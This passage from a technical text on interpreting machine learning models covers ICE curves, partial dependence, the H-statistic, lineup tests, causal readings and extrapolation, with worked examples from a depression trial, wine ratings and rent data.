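Splitting X3 at 0.5 makes the upper group uniform, but the lower group, with three quarters of the observations, is still mixed. Its average slope is −1 and its mean squared distance is 8/3, so the overall mean squared distance is 0.75 · 8/3 = 2. Splitting at zero is best. With a small neural network fitted to 500 observations, GADGET split X3 at −0.003, which removed 98.6 per cent of the differences between the curves for X1.

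*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a paper on models made up of such regions, shows that the mean squared distance is also the smallest squared error that a single curve can have when it represents every observation in the region. In the table, one curve for all the data has an error of 3, and two curves, one for each sign of X3, have no error.

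GADGET can also compare the local effects that ALE plots use, which helps when features are correlated. In a second version of the example, X1 equals X3 plus a little noise, so the data contain almost no observations with a low X1 and a high X3. The ICE curves still cover these combinations, but the local effects use only observations close to each value of X1. Using the local effects, GADGET again split on X3 at about the right place.

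REPID and GADGET choose one split at a time, so both can miss the three-feature interaction that colouring does not reveal. If the slope of X1 is 3 when X2 and X3 have the same sign and −3 otherwise, splitting either feature at zero leaves the mean squared distance at 3. Splitting on both would reduce it to zero, but the first split alone gives no reduction on which the search could select it.

### Explaining a single observation

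Two recent methods start from one observation and examine how other features change a feature's effect for that observation. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool in which the user adds features one at a time. Its main example is a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The first curve shows the average prediction for each hour of the day. If the chosen observation is from a winter weekend, the user can restrict the average to weekends, which removes the rush-hour peaks, and then to weekends in winter. The number of features has no fixed limit, so FINCH can show interactions that coloured curves or a two-dimensional plot cannot.

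FINCH averages predictions for real observations only. This avoids extrapolation, but the curves mix the effect of the plotted feature with the effects of features that vary with it, as the conditional average for the four flats does. The groups also become less similar to the chosen case when data are scarce, because each must contain at least 50 observations, a tenth of all tracts in the Boston data. Five machine learning experts who tried the tool gave it a high usability score of 82 out of 100, but all five struggled with an optional view that separates interactions from main effects.

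Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, replaces the curves with a label. The method compares two numbers for each feature. The standalone effect is the height of the mean-centred partial dependence curve at the observation's own value. The in-context effect is the corresponding height of the observation's own ICE curve, measured from that curve's mean. If the two are about equal, the label is "standalone", and if both are negligible it is "inactive". The other labels describe interactions:

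- "Amplified" means that the effect is stronger in context.
- "Reversed" means that it has the opposite sign.
- "Redundant" means that it is weaker because the other features already produce much of the same change.
- "Gated" means that it is weaker and nothing replaces it.

In REPID's test case, the average slope of X2 is 4, so the standalone effect at X2 = 0.5 is 2. For observations with slopes of −8, 0, 8 and 16, the in-context effects are −4, 0, 4 and 8. The first is labelled "reversed", the second "gated" and the other two "amplified".

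In tests with known answers, Oh's method labelled 86 to 88 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the type of model. It recognised every reversed effect but only about three quarters of the gated and redundant ones. The labels do not show which other feature is involved, so Oh adds a separate calculation for pairs of features. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large standalone effect, and the part due to interactions changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

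## A depression trial and a wine data set: testing whether an interaction is real

The methods described so far find interactions in the fitted model, which may not exist in the process that produced the data. Gao and Sun (2026) point out in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that a flexible model has an interaction on nearly every pair of features even when the data have none, because it also fits noise. If a few older unmarried patients in a small trial happen to recover on a drug, trees that split on age, marital status and treatment may fit this chance result, and those patients' ICE curves will then differ from the rest.

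ICE curves can differ because of accidental interactions in the fitted model. This is no problem for an analyst who only wants to know what the model will predict, because accidental interactions affect its predictions as much as real ones do. But an analyst who wants to learn about patients needs to know how much the curves would have differed without any real interaction. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this and apply it to a depression trial and a collection of Portuguese wines.

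### Treatment and marital status

The trial's response is a patient's score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means fewer symptoms. The trial compared a placebo, cognitive therapy (one-on-one counselling) and the antidepressant paroxetine, and recorded 37 covariates, such as age, income and previous treatment. Goldstein and colleagues left out the placebo group and analysed the other 156 patients. In a linear additive model, the difference between the two active treatments was not statistically significant. But such a model gives every patient the same treatment effect, so it would miss effects that run in opposite directions for different patients and cancel out on average.

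They then fitted BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts with a sum of many small regression trees and limits the contribution of each. Its R², the share of the variance in the response that the model accounts for, was about 0.40 on the patients used to fit it. That figure is probably too optimistic, because an ordinary linear regression fitted to 38 features of pure noise for 156 patients would reach an R² of about 0.25 on average. Limiting each tree's contribution should reduce this problem, but Goldstein and colleagues report no R² for new patients.

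Treatment has only two values, 0 for cognitive therapy and 1 for paroxetine, so each ICE curve is a straight line between two predictions, one for the treatment the patient received and one for the treatment they did not. The partial dependence plot was flat, but the ICE lines crossed. After centring, the predicted effects of switching to paroxetine ran from −3 to +3 points. This spread is almost 20 per cent of the range of observed scores, and Goldstein and colleagues consider it highly significant clinically. When they coloured the lines by marital status, married patients generally had better predicted outcomes on cognitive therapy and unmarried patients on paroxetine.

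### pH and alcohol

The wine data contain 11 chemical measurements for about 5,000 white wines from the vinho verde region. The response is the median score, on a scale from 1 to 10, that three tasters gave each wine in a blind tasting. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a small neural network with three hidden units, which had an in-sample R² of about 0.37. The network has only 40 weights and was fitted to about 5,000 wines, so overfitting can account for very little of that R².

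On average, the predicted score rose steadily with pH. Colouring the curves by alcohol content showed that this was mainly true of the stronger wines. For many weaker wines, the prediction fell as pH increased from its lowest values. It rose again only at higher pH values for which the data contain no such wines. Between the lowest and the highest pH, predictions changed by up to roughly 40 per cent of the range of the response. Goldstein and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the number of hidden units and on the penalty for large weights.

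Judging by the size of the effects, the wine data have the stronger interaction. The visual test gave the opposite result.

### The lineup test

The test works like a police lineup. A viewer tries to pick out the real ICE plot from a set of plots made with artificial data that contain no interaction with the plotted feature. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit an additive model g(x) + h(c) to the data, where g depends only on the plotted feature and h on all the others. Goldstein and colleagues use backfitting, which alternates between fitting g to what h leaves unexplained and fitting h to what g leaves unexplained.
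2. Subtract the additive model's predictions from the responses to get the residuals.
3. Create artificial responses by resampling the residuals and adding them to the additive predictions. If the noise is larger for some observations than for others, keep the size of each residual in place and shuffle only the signs.
4. Fit the original type of model to the artificial responses, using the real features.
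5. Draw its ICE plot in the same form as the real one. This is a null plot.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are 19 null plots, and insert the real plot among them at random.
7. Ask a viewer which of the 20 plots looks different.

Curves in a null plot may not be parallel, but only noise or the way the model learns can cause this. If the real data have no interaction either, the real plot is one of 20 similar plots, and the viewer picks it with probability 1/20. A correct choice is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level. The viewer does not have to know what an interaction looks like.

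In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify, and Goldstein and colleagues think it would have stood out among more than 20 plots. In the wine lineup, the real plot and one null plot both had larger effects and more strongly curved lines than most of the others. A viewer who chose the real plot would have a significant result, but could easily have chosen the null plot instead. Goldstein and colleagues conclude there is "only modest evidence" of an interaction with pH.

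The structure of the network probably explains much of the spread in the wine plots. Each hidden unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of all 11 features. The slope of that function depends on the whole sum, so the effect of pH within a unit depends on alcohol and the other features. With only three hidden units, the network usually can't represent an additive function exactly, so its ICE curves will differ in shape even if the data contain no interaction.

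The wine result does not show that pH acts additively, because a weak interaction is hard to see against this background. Suppose chance and the learning method alone give the slopes of the ICE curves a standard deviation of 1. A real interaction that independently adds a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the total to √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. Few viewers would notice a plot 12 per cent more spread out than the others. An interaction that adds a standard deviation of 3 would raise the total to about 3.2, which viewers would easily notice.

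### How far to trust the lineup

The test depends on how well the additive model in step 1 fits. If that model overfits, its residuals are smaller than the real noise, so the artificial data have too little noise. The null plots then look too orderly, and the real plot can stand out even if there is no interaction. This is a concern in the depression trial, where the additive model also used BART to fit the 37 covariates. In a linear regression with 38 features and 156 patients, the residuals have on average only 75 per cent of the variance of the noise. An additive model that underfits leaves part of the main effects in the residuals, which makes the null plots messier and a real interaction harder to spot.

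The test also needs a viewer who has not already seen the real plot, since anyone who has can recognise it. Goldstein and colleagues print both real plots several pages before the lineups, so their readers are not impartial viewers. A second viewer's correct choice does not reduce the significance level to 1/400, because both viewers may choose the same plot if it happens to look odd by chance.

Testing many features makes false discoveries more likely. An analyst who made one lineup for each of the trial's 38 features could expect to pick the real plot about twice by luck alone. Keeping the chance of any false discovery below 5 per cent would require 760 plots in each lineup, far more than anyone could compare by eye.

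The trial lineup is evidence that the effect of treatment depends on something, but it does not show that marital status is responsible. Goldstein and colleagues chose marital status from 37 covariates to colour the plot, and a correlated covariate could produce a similar pattern.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, had already proposed a numerical measure of interaction, the H-statistic that Britton later used to check the labels of VINE's clusters:

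H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)².

Here PDⱼₖ is the partial dependence on features j and k together, and the sums run over the observations. All three functions are centered to have mean zero over the data. If the two features do not interact, PDⱼₖ is the sum of PDⱼ and PDₖ, and H² is zero. Otherwise, H² is the share of the variation in PDⱼₖ that the separate curves do not capture.

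In the rent example, the four flats' predicted rents have a mean of 1,000 euros. The rent formula has only two features, so the joint partial dependence is the predicted rent minus 1,000.

| Flat | Joint | Rooms alone | Score alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −800 | −525 | −375 | 100 |
| B | −400 | −175 | −125 | −100 |
| C | 200 | 175 | 125 | −100 |
| D | 1,000 | 525 | 375 | 100 |

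The squared differences add up to 40,000 and the squared joint values to 1,840,000, so H², their ratio, is about 0.02. H² is low even though an extra room costs 200 euros in the worst location and 500 in the best. Bigger flats are in better locations, so the two main effects reinforce each other and make the denominator large.

A second version of the statistic measures whether one feature interacts with any of the others. An analyst can use it to select features before examining pairs.

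Friedman and Popescu also show how to find which values of H can arise by chance. They fit an additive model, add shuffled residuals to its predictions, refit the full model to these artificial responses and calculate H again. After many repetitions, the analyst can compare H from the real data with the values from data without interactions. The lineup works the same way, except that a viewer compares plots instead of values of H.

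Dividing by the joint variation makes H unstable when the main effects are small. Gao and Sun give an example with independent features that are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true function is 10·x₁ + x₁·x₂, and the fitted model is

f = 10·x₁ + x₁·x₂ + ε·x₃·x₄,

where ε is a tiny error. For x₁ and x₂, the main effect has a variance of 100 and the interaction a variance of 1, so H² = 1/101. For x₃ and x₄ there is no main effect, so H² = ε²/ε² = 1. The accidental interaction gets the highest possible share, however small ε is, while the real one gets about 0.01.

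Fitted models show the same problem. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated observations with five relevant and five irrelevant features. Using H, they correctly identified the only real interaction, but they also found many strong, spurious interactions among the irrelevant features. Herbinger and colleagues found that reducing a feature's main effect from 1 to 0.1 raised its H-statistic, although the interaction had not changed.

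Inglis and colleagues therefore drop the denominator and take the square root of the average squared difference, so the result is in the units of the prediction. For the four flats, it is 100 euros. In their simulation, this removed most of the false interactions. Gao and Sun tested a similar score on twelve functions with known interactions. In the same boosted-tree models, the top 15 pairs included 88 per cent of the true interactions without the denominator and 48 per cent with it.

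*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes three further problems with interpreting H: it can exceed 1, it may be unstable when analysts use a sample of the data to save time, and it has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

### Correlated features and repeated fits

Correlation between features can create a false interaction whichever denominator is used. Suppose the true function contains x₁² and x₂ is almost equal to x₁. The product x₁·x₂ then fits nearly as well, and a model may learn it instead. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial false interactions. When Inglis and colleagues gave two features in their simulation a correlation of about 0.92, a moderate false interaction appeared between them even without the denominator. Refitting to artificial responses offers some protection, because the artificial data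 keep the real features and can lead the model to the same false interaction again.

But refitting takes a lot of computing when there are many pairs. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and a test that ranks the real value among B refits cannot produce a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that, after correcting for the number of tests, keeping three interactions would require about 63,000 refits, or five days of computing in their set-up. Instead, they train two models on separate parts of the data and check whether the second reproduces the interaction patterns of the first.

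They applied this to 678,013 French motor insurance policies. In one split of the data, the strongest interaction was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78 per cent of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3 per cent of it, because the two models had learned different regional corrections for new cars.

This method needs a lot of data, since it divides the observations into three parts. In the depression trial, each part would have 52 patients. It also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features, because both models can learn the same false interaction. In one simulation, Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features. With boosted trees, the test kept the real pair in all 20 runs, but in 19 of them it also kept two false pairs that involved the copies.

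A simpler check is whether allowing interactions improves predictions for new observations. In a simulation by Friedman and Popescu with several real interactions, allowing them reduced the error from 0.61 to 0.49, where 1 is the error from always predicting the median. On 10,459 credit applications, Gao and Sun found that boosted trees with interactions predicted slightly worse than an additive model. This is evidence that the interactions in that model did not, on balance, improve its predictions, but the comparison cannot show which of them were real.

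### A sensitivity index from ICE curves

In December 2025, Palar and colleagues proposed an index for engineers who want to rank the inputs of a simulation. The ICE-based score is the average of the standard deviations of a feature's ICE curves. They supplement this with the standard deviation of the individual curve scores, to measure how much the size of the effect varies between observations. The table compares both measures with the older partial dependence score for the formula from the first ICE simulation and for the rent example.

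| Feature | Interacts? | Partial dependence score | ICE-based score | Spread of curve scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | No | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| X2 | Yes | about 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| X3 | Yes | about 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Rooms | Yes | 452 | 452 | 167 |

Neither comparison is enough alone. The spread does not reveal the interaction of X2, because a line with a slope of −5 has the same standard deviation as one with a slope of 5. Palar and colleagues mention this limitation. They also treat equal partial dependence and ICE-based scores as a sign that there is no interaction, but the scores for rooms are equal despite the interaction with location. This is consistent with their own proof that the scores are equal whenever the model is a product g(x)·h(c) and h is never negative.

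Another measure is the correlation between each ICE curve and the partial dependence curve. If the correlations vary widely, interactions change the shape or direction of the effect, not just its size. The measure is unusable when the average curve is almost flat, as it is for X2 and X3, and it can draw attention to unimportant features. In a model of the load on a wind turbine tower, based on 2,000 simulated cases, wind speed mattered most, but the standard deviation of its correlations was only 0.06. The highest standard deviation, 0.57, was for wind direction relative to the platform, which had almost no effect on the load.

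The index was more informative in a model of drag on aircraft wing sections, which used 6,600 simulations of 510 shapes. One parameter of the lower surface increased drag at positive angles of attack and decreased it at smaller angles, so its effects partly cancelled in the partial dependence plot.

Palar and colleagues assume that the features are independent, and they require the model to have an R² above 0.95 before they interpret it. Their two engineering models reached 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out data. The simulated outputs also have no measurement noise, which makes accidental interactions unlikely. The depression model, by contrast, has an in-sample R² of 0.40. Since the ICE-based score is never below the partial dependence score, accidental differences in the shapes of the curves tend to raise it above that score even if the true relationship is additive. The index has no significance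 test, so an analyst would have to compare it with values from artificial data, as with H.

### When a curve describes a cause

A real interaction may still not be causal. In the depression trial, one end of each ICE line is a prediction of the patient's score under the treatment they did not receive. Goldstein and colleagues interpret this end as a counterfactual, an estimate of how the same patient might have responded. Random assignment justifies this interpretation because it leaves the two treatment groups differing only by chance in everything else, including unrecorded characteristics. The scores of patients who took paroxetine can then be used to estimate the scores that similar patients in the therapy group would have had on it.

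The difference f(1, c) − f(0, c) therefore estimates the average treatment effect among patients with covariates c, not the effect for any one patient, because two people with the same covariates may respond differently. Its accuracy depends on the fitted model. *Tree-Based Bayesian Treatment Effect Analysis* (2018) adapts ICE plots to show these estimates directly, so an analyst can look for groups who respond differently.

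The trial randomly assigned treatment but not marital status, so only the treatment's effect can be read as causal. The coloured plot therefore cannot show that marriage makes therapy more effective.

For features that nobody randomised, Zhao and Hastie start from the observation that partial dependence has the same formula as back-door adjustment, a method for estimating causal effects from observational data that Judea Pearl developed:

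E[Y | do(x)] = E[ E(Y | x, C) ].

The left side is what the mean response would be if someone set the feature to x for everybody. The outer expectation on the right is taken over the marginal distribution of the other features, C. If the model's prediction f(x, C) is a good estimate of E(Y | x, C), the right side is the partial dependence function.

The equation is true only under two conditions, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* sets out:

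- C contains no consequences of the plotted feature.
- C blocks every back-door path, which is a path between the feature and the response that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature. A common cause of both creates such a path.

Zhao and Hastie therefore require a model that predicts well, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject, and suitable plots. Under the same conditions, an ICE curve estimates the average response of observations with the same values for the other features, at least where the data contain similar cases.

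The wine data probably do not meet these conditions. Riper grapes tend to give wine more alcohol and a higher pH, and ripeness also affects the taste in other ways. Ripeness is therefore a common cause of pH and the tasters' scores, and the 11 chemical measurements capture it only in part. In practice, a winemaker who lowers the pH by adding acid also changes the wine's acid content, which the ICE curve for pH keeps fixed.

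If C does include consequences of the plotted feature, the curve leaves out part of the effect. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from salt intake and blood pressure. The ICE curve for salt holds blood pressure constant, so it omits any harm from salt raising blood pressure. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that ICE curves coincide with natural direct effect curves, which show the part of an effect that does not pass through other features. Its total dependence plot instead lets blood pressure change with salt as a causal model specifies. Gao and Zhao extend this kind of analysis to interactions in *Counterfactual Explanability of Black-Box Prediction Models*. Their measure also applies when features depend on one another, provided that a causal diagram can describe the dependence.

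## An empty region of the data: ICE curves and extrapolation

An ICE curve covers the whole range of a feature, including values that never occur together with the observation's other features. Goldstein and colleagues designed a simulation to show what a model may predict there. Its formula is

Y = 10·X1² + 1(X2 ≥ 0) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features lie between −1 and 1, so a scatterplot of one against the other is a square with four quadrants. Each of the 1,000 observations falls with equal probability into one of three: both features negative, only X1 positive, or only X2 positive. No observation has both features positive. The formula is additive, so its ICE curves for X1 all have the shape of the same parabola, and the curves for observations with X2 ≥ 0 lie 1 above the others.

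### One observed point on each curve

Only one point on an ICE curve, at the observation's own value of the feature, is a prediction for a real input. Goldstein and colleagues call all the other points extrapolations, but some are much riskier than others. For an observation with X1 = −0.5 and X2 = 0.5, moving X1 to −0.6 gives an input with about ten real observations within a distance of 0.1. Moving it to 0.6 gives an input whose nearest possible neighbour is 0.5 away.

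Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest and marked the observed point on each curve with a dot. The dots alone do not reveal the gap, because about a third of them lie to the right of zero. Coloring the curves by X2, red for negative values and blue for the rest, reveals it. The red curves, about 667 of them, have dots across the whole range, while the 333 or so blue curves have dots only to the left of zero. Each curve has just one dot, so a long stretch without one means nothing on a single curve, but it is informative when hundreds of similar curves all lack dots in the same place.

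To the right of zero, the blue curves rise roughly in proportion to X1², although the forest had no training data there. The forest cannot have extrapolated the parabola, because each regression tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average response of the training observations in each one. A rectangle that covers part of the empty quadrant must therefore also extend into a quadrant with data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines individual trees from forests fitted to two strongly correlated features. In the empty corners, each tree predicted a local average from one of the two neighbouring corners that contained data.

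The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for the simulation at X1 = 0.8 and X2 = 0.5. If a tree's rectangle extends downwards, it contains observations with X1 near 0.8 and negative X2, and the tree predicts about 10 · 0.64 = 6.4. If the rectangle extends to the left, it contains observations with X1 just below zero and positive X2, and the tree predicts about 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of tree, the forest would predict 3.7, while the formula gives 7.4. The blue curve would rise with X1², but half as steeply as the formula.

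### Two models that agree on the data

Nothing in the data shows that 7.4 is right. Let model A be the formula without the noise. Let model B be the same, except that it predicts 1 whenever both features are positive. The table shows each model's ICE curves for two observations, one with positive X2 and one with negative X2.

| Value given to X1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
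| Model A, X2 = 0.5 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Model B, X2 = 0.5 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Models A and B, X2 = −0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

The models give identical predictions for every observation, so they have the same error on the training data. Their error is also the same on any test data from the same source, because those observations would also lie outside the empty quadrant. We therefore cannot use cross-validation to choose between them. Where their curves differ, the difference comes from the learning algorithm, not the data.

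When features are dependent, extrapolation alone can produce ICE curves of different shapes, which matters for detecting interactions. In model A the two curves are parallel, exactly 1 apart. In model B the upper curve flattens at zero and ends 9 below the other, which is a large interaction between X1 and X2. The plot describes model B correctly, but the data contain no evidence for the interaction. The lineup test also offers some protection here, since a forest refitted to additive responses would have to extrapolate into the same empty quadrant.

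Dependence between features causes the problem only if the model is flexible enough to behave differently away from the data. Hooker and Mentch prove that the ICE curves of a least-squares linear regression are straight lines with the coefficient as their slope, however strongly the features are correlated. In one of their simulations, the response equals x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They fitted 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks. Near the data, the forests' average prediction depended almost entirely on x₁, but in the empty corners it also depended on x₂. The networks' predictions mainly differed from one another, and differed more further from the data. Refitting a network several times can thus reveal the problem, whereas refitted forests may all be wrong in the same way.

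Herbinger and colleagues show how this can mislead a search for interactions. They returned to the GADGET example in which the sign of X3 reverses the effect of X1, but gave the two features a correlation of 0.9. In each of 30 runs, they fitted a neural network and a generalised additive model that included the correct interaction. The mean squared test errors were almost equal, at 0.104 for the network and 0.107 for the additive model. GADGET should split on X3, but with ICE curves it selected X3 first in 97 per cent of runs for the additive model and only 70 per cent for the network. With the local effects from ALE plots, it always selected X3. It also did so every time with ICE curves when the correlation was 0.7 or less.

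The same extrapolated predictions enter partial dependence averages, while ALE plots largely avoid them.

### Marking, cutting and grouping the curves

Marking the observed points takes at most one extra prediction per curve. In the pH curves of the weaker wines, these marks showed that the rise was extrapolated. But to find a gap, an analyst has to colour the curves by the right feature, and this gets harder as the number of features grows. Splitting each of ten features at its median creates 1,024 regions, so 1,000 observations cannot fill them all. Colouring by one feature would reveal few of the gaps.

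Another remedy is to restrict each curve to plausible values of the feature. Hooker and Mentch draw a curve as a solid line where the plotted feature is within two standard deviations of its mean, both conditional on the observation's other features, and as a broken line elsewhere. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times the overall one, so the solid part is less than half as long as the corresponding range for the whole data set.

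Hooker and Mentch could calculate these ranges because they generated the data themselves. With real data, an analyst must estimate the feature's distribution conditional on the other features, which is difficult when there are many of them. With a poor estimate, the analyst may cut off reliable parts of a curve or keep unreliable ones.

Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the solid parts of the curves. In the simulation with the empty quadrant, the red curves would be solid throughout, but the blue curves would be solid only to the left of zero. The formula would then give an average of 10·X1² + 1/3 on the left, where a third of the curves are blue, and 10·X1² on the right. The average would drop by 1/3 at zero because it no longer includes the blue curves, although no individual curve drops there.

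Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, propose drawing separate plots for groups of observations in which the plotted feature depends less on the other features. They find the groups with a decision tree that predicts the plotted feature from the others. Unlike the splits of REPID and GADGET, this tree's splits do not depend on the model's predictions. Within each group, they draw an ordinary partial dependence curve from the lowest to the highest value observed there. An analyst can draw ICE curves in the same groups.

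For the simulation, the tree would split X2 at zero. X1 ranges from −1 to 1 in the group with negative X2 and from −1 to 0 in the group with positive X2, and within each group X1 does not depend on X2. The two restricted plots therefore contain no predictions for the empty quadrant.

Molnar and colleagues also used the method on a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals. For temperature, the tree grouped the days by season and, in summer, by humidity. Higher temperatures made no difference to predicted rentals on humid summer days and slightly reduced them on dry ones. The partial dependence curve for all days could not show this difference, and its value at high temperatures included predictions for hot winter days.

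The method has several costs:

- There are more curves to read. A tree with three levels of splits can produce eight groups, which Molnar and colleagues consider too many for one plot.
- Each average curve is less precise. If the features are in fact independent, a group with a quarter of the observations gives a curve with four times the variance.
- Some extrapolation remains when the features are related along a continuous line. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, splitting one at its mean only reduces the correlation within each half to about 0.78.
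- The method works poorly when the plotted feature depends on many others, because the tree then needs many splits.

A shallow tree can still help a great deal. Molnar and colleagues tested the groups on 42 data sets by shuffling a feature within each group and measuring how closely the result resembled the real data. Shuffling within the groups from even a single split worked much better than shuffling over the whole data set, and trees with three or four levels did almost as well as trees with 30.

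### When to keep the whole curve

Cutting and grouping are useful for judging what the data support. Someone who plans to use a model may instead need to know what it will predict for inputs unlike its training data. If a hospital uses a risk model on patients younger than any in the training data, the model will still return predictions, reliable or not. The extrapolated parts of an ICE curve show what such predictions would be. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* notes that methods that change one feature independently of the others extrapolate, but give insight into how the model works.

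Goldstein and colleagues suggest using these parts of the curves to choose a model. Someone with good reason to believe that the parabola continues into the empty quadrant could reject model B, even though both models have the same test error. They also suggest comparing the ICE plots of several learning algorithms, and drawing curves for randomly generated inputs to explore regions without observations. Drawing the unsupported parts as broken lines lets readers see them and recognize them as extrapolations.

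Some combinations of feature values are impossible, not just absent from the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children. No response exists for such an input, so a prediction for it cannot be right or wrong. A data-entry error could still cause the model to make such a prediction.

Other missing combinations are the ones researchers want to know about, such as two drugs that nobody has tested together. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, trained models on measurements of cells exposed to one drug at a time and tested them on combinations. Single-drug data can't fully determine a combination's effect. One of the two doses is always zero, so their product is also zero, and a model can include any multiple of that product without changing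 its predictions for the training data.

Šola and colleagues' own method, DExtrI, uses assumptions to make up for the missing data on combinations. One is that random noise acts inside the interaction, so the spread of responses to single drugs carries information about combinations. They prove that single-drug data determine the responses to combinations if these assumptions hold. The table gives the mean squared errors on combinations in two collections of drug tests, scaled so that 1 is the variance of the single-drug responses.

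| Model | O'Neil data | ALMANAC data |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive neural network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the O'Neil data, but the additive network, which cannot represent interactions, was best on ALMANAC. The single-drug measurements could not have shown this difference, because measuring a model's error on combinations requires testing combinations.

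## Two nearly identical features: how ALE plots are computed

When two features are nearly identical, most of the predictions behind a partial dependence plot are extrapolations. Apley and Zhu demonstrate the consequences with an example in which the right answer is known. They placed 200 points at random along the line x2 = x1 between 0 and 1, and added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both coordinates. The two features have a correlation of about 0.97. The response is

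Y = X1 + X2²,

with no noise, so a good plot should show a straight line for X1 and half of a parabola for X2.

Apley and Zhu fitted a single regression tree and chose its size by cross-validation. The best tree had about 100 leaves, or one for every two observations. A tree this large would normally overfit, but here the response contains no noise.

### What the tree predicts away from the line

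To compute the partial dependence at x1 = 0.3, we combine 0.3 with all 200 values of x2. In the data, nearly all observations with x1 close to 0.3 have an x2 between about 0.16 and 0.44. Roughly 70% of the combinations have an x2 outside that interval.

Apley and Zhu's slides *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models* show the top of the tree, pruned to eight leaves. The tree first divides the data into four strips by x2, then splits each strip once on x1. The table shows the three lower strips.

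| Strip of x2 | Threshold for x1 | Prediction below the threshold | Prediction above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.345 | 0.195 | 0.118 | 0.358 |
| 0.345 to 0.595 | 0.48 | 0.574 | 0.846 |
| 0.595 to 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.070 | 1.310 |

In the top strip, the small tree predicts 1.620 for a point with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. The prediction is too high because the tree averages training responses from points near the line, where x1 is also large.

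Each threshold for x1 applies in only one strip. As x1 passes 0.195, the prediction rises by 0.240 for the roughly 35 per cent of observations with x2 below 0.345 and stays the same for the rest, so the partial dependence rises by only 0.083. The next two thresholds add 0.068 and 0.052. The curve therefore rises by about 0.20 between x1 = 0.1 and x1 = 0.8, while the true effect is 0.7.

For x2 the error is in the opposite direction. At x1 = 0.9, the prediction jumps from 0.358 to 0.846 as x2 passes 0.345. Close to the line, it rises only from 0.358 to 0.574 at the same step. Between x2 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.7, the partial dependence of the small tree rises by about 0.83, compared with a true rise of 0.45. Much of the effect of x1 appears in the tree as an effect of x2, but only where there are no data.

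The full tree has finer steps but the same faults. Apley and Zhu found that its partial dependence was much too high for small x1 and much too low for small x2.

### Marginal plots

An obvious remedy is the conditional average that Friedman rejected, which uses only observations whose x1 really is close to the plotted value. Its graph is called a marginal plot, or M plot:

M(x) = E[ f(X, C) | X = x ].

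The M plot, or marginal plot, estimates its value at x by averaging the predictions for observations in a small neighbourhood of x. The name comes from ignoring, or marginalising over, the other features. It is confusing because the M plot uses the conditional distribution of those features, while the partial dependence plot uses their marginal distribution. Some software also calls partial dependence plots marginal plots.

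As with the four flats, the result mixes the effects of both features. For the true formula, it is

M(x1) = x1 + E[ X2² | X1 = x1 ] ≈ x1 + x1².

Between 0.1 and 0.8, the M plot for X1 rises by 1.33, almost twice the true effect of X1. The M plot for X2 is approximately x2 + x2², so the two plots are nearly the same curve, and a reader cannot tell which feature has the linear effect and which the quadratic one. In regression, the same problem is called omitted variable bias. If an analyst leaves out a relevant feature, the coefficients of features correlated with it absorb part of its effect.

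An M plot can even show an effect for a feature that the model ignores. *Accumulated Local Effects*, a page in the documentation of the Python library Alibi, gives the example f = x2, where the M plot for x1 is not flat if x1 and x2 are correlated. An M plot can also hide effects that cancel each other. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes two highly correlated features with equally strong but opposing effects on a patient's risk. An M plot for either feature would show little of these effects. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, knows of no scientific recommendation in favour of M plots.

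### Averaging differences

ALE plots use the same nearby observations as M plots, but average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. We first divide the range of the plotted feature into bins. For each observation, we make two predictions, with the feature set to the lower and upper edges of its bin and the other features unchanged. The difference between the two predictions is the observation's local effect. We average the local effects within each bin, add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

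Here is the calculation for x1 with six invented observations, three bins and the true formula x1 + x2² as the model.

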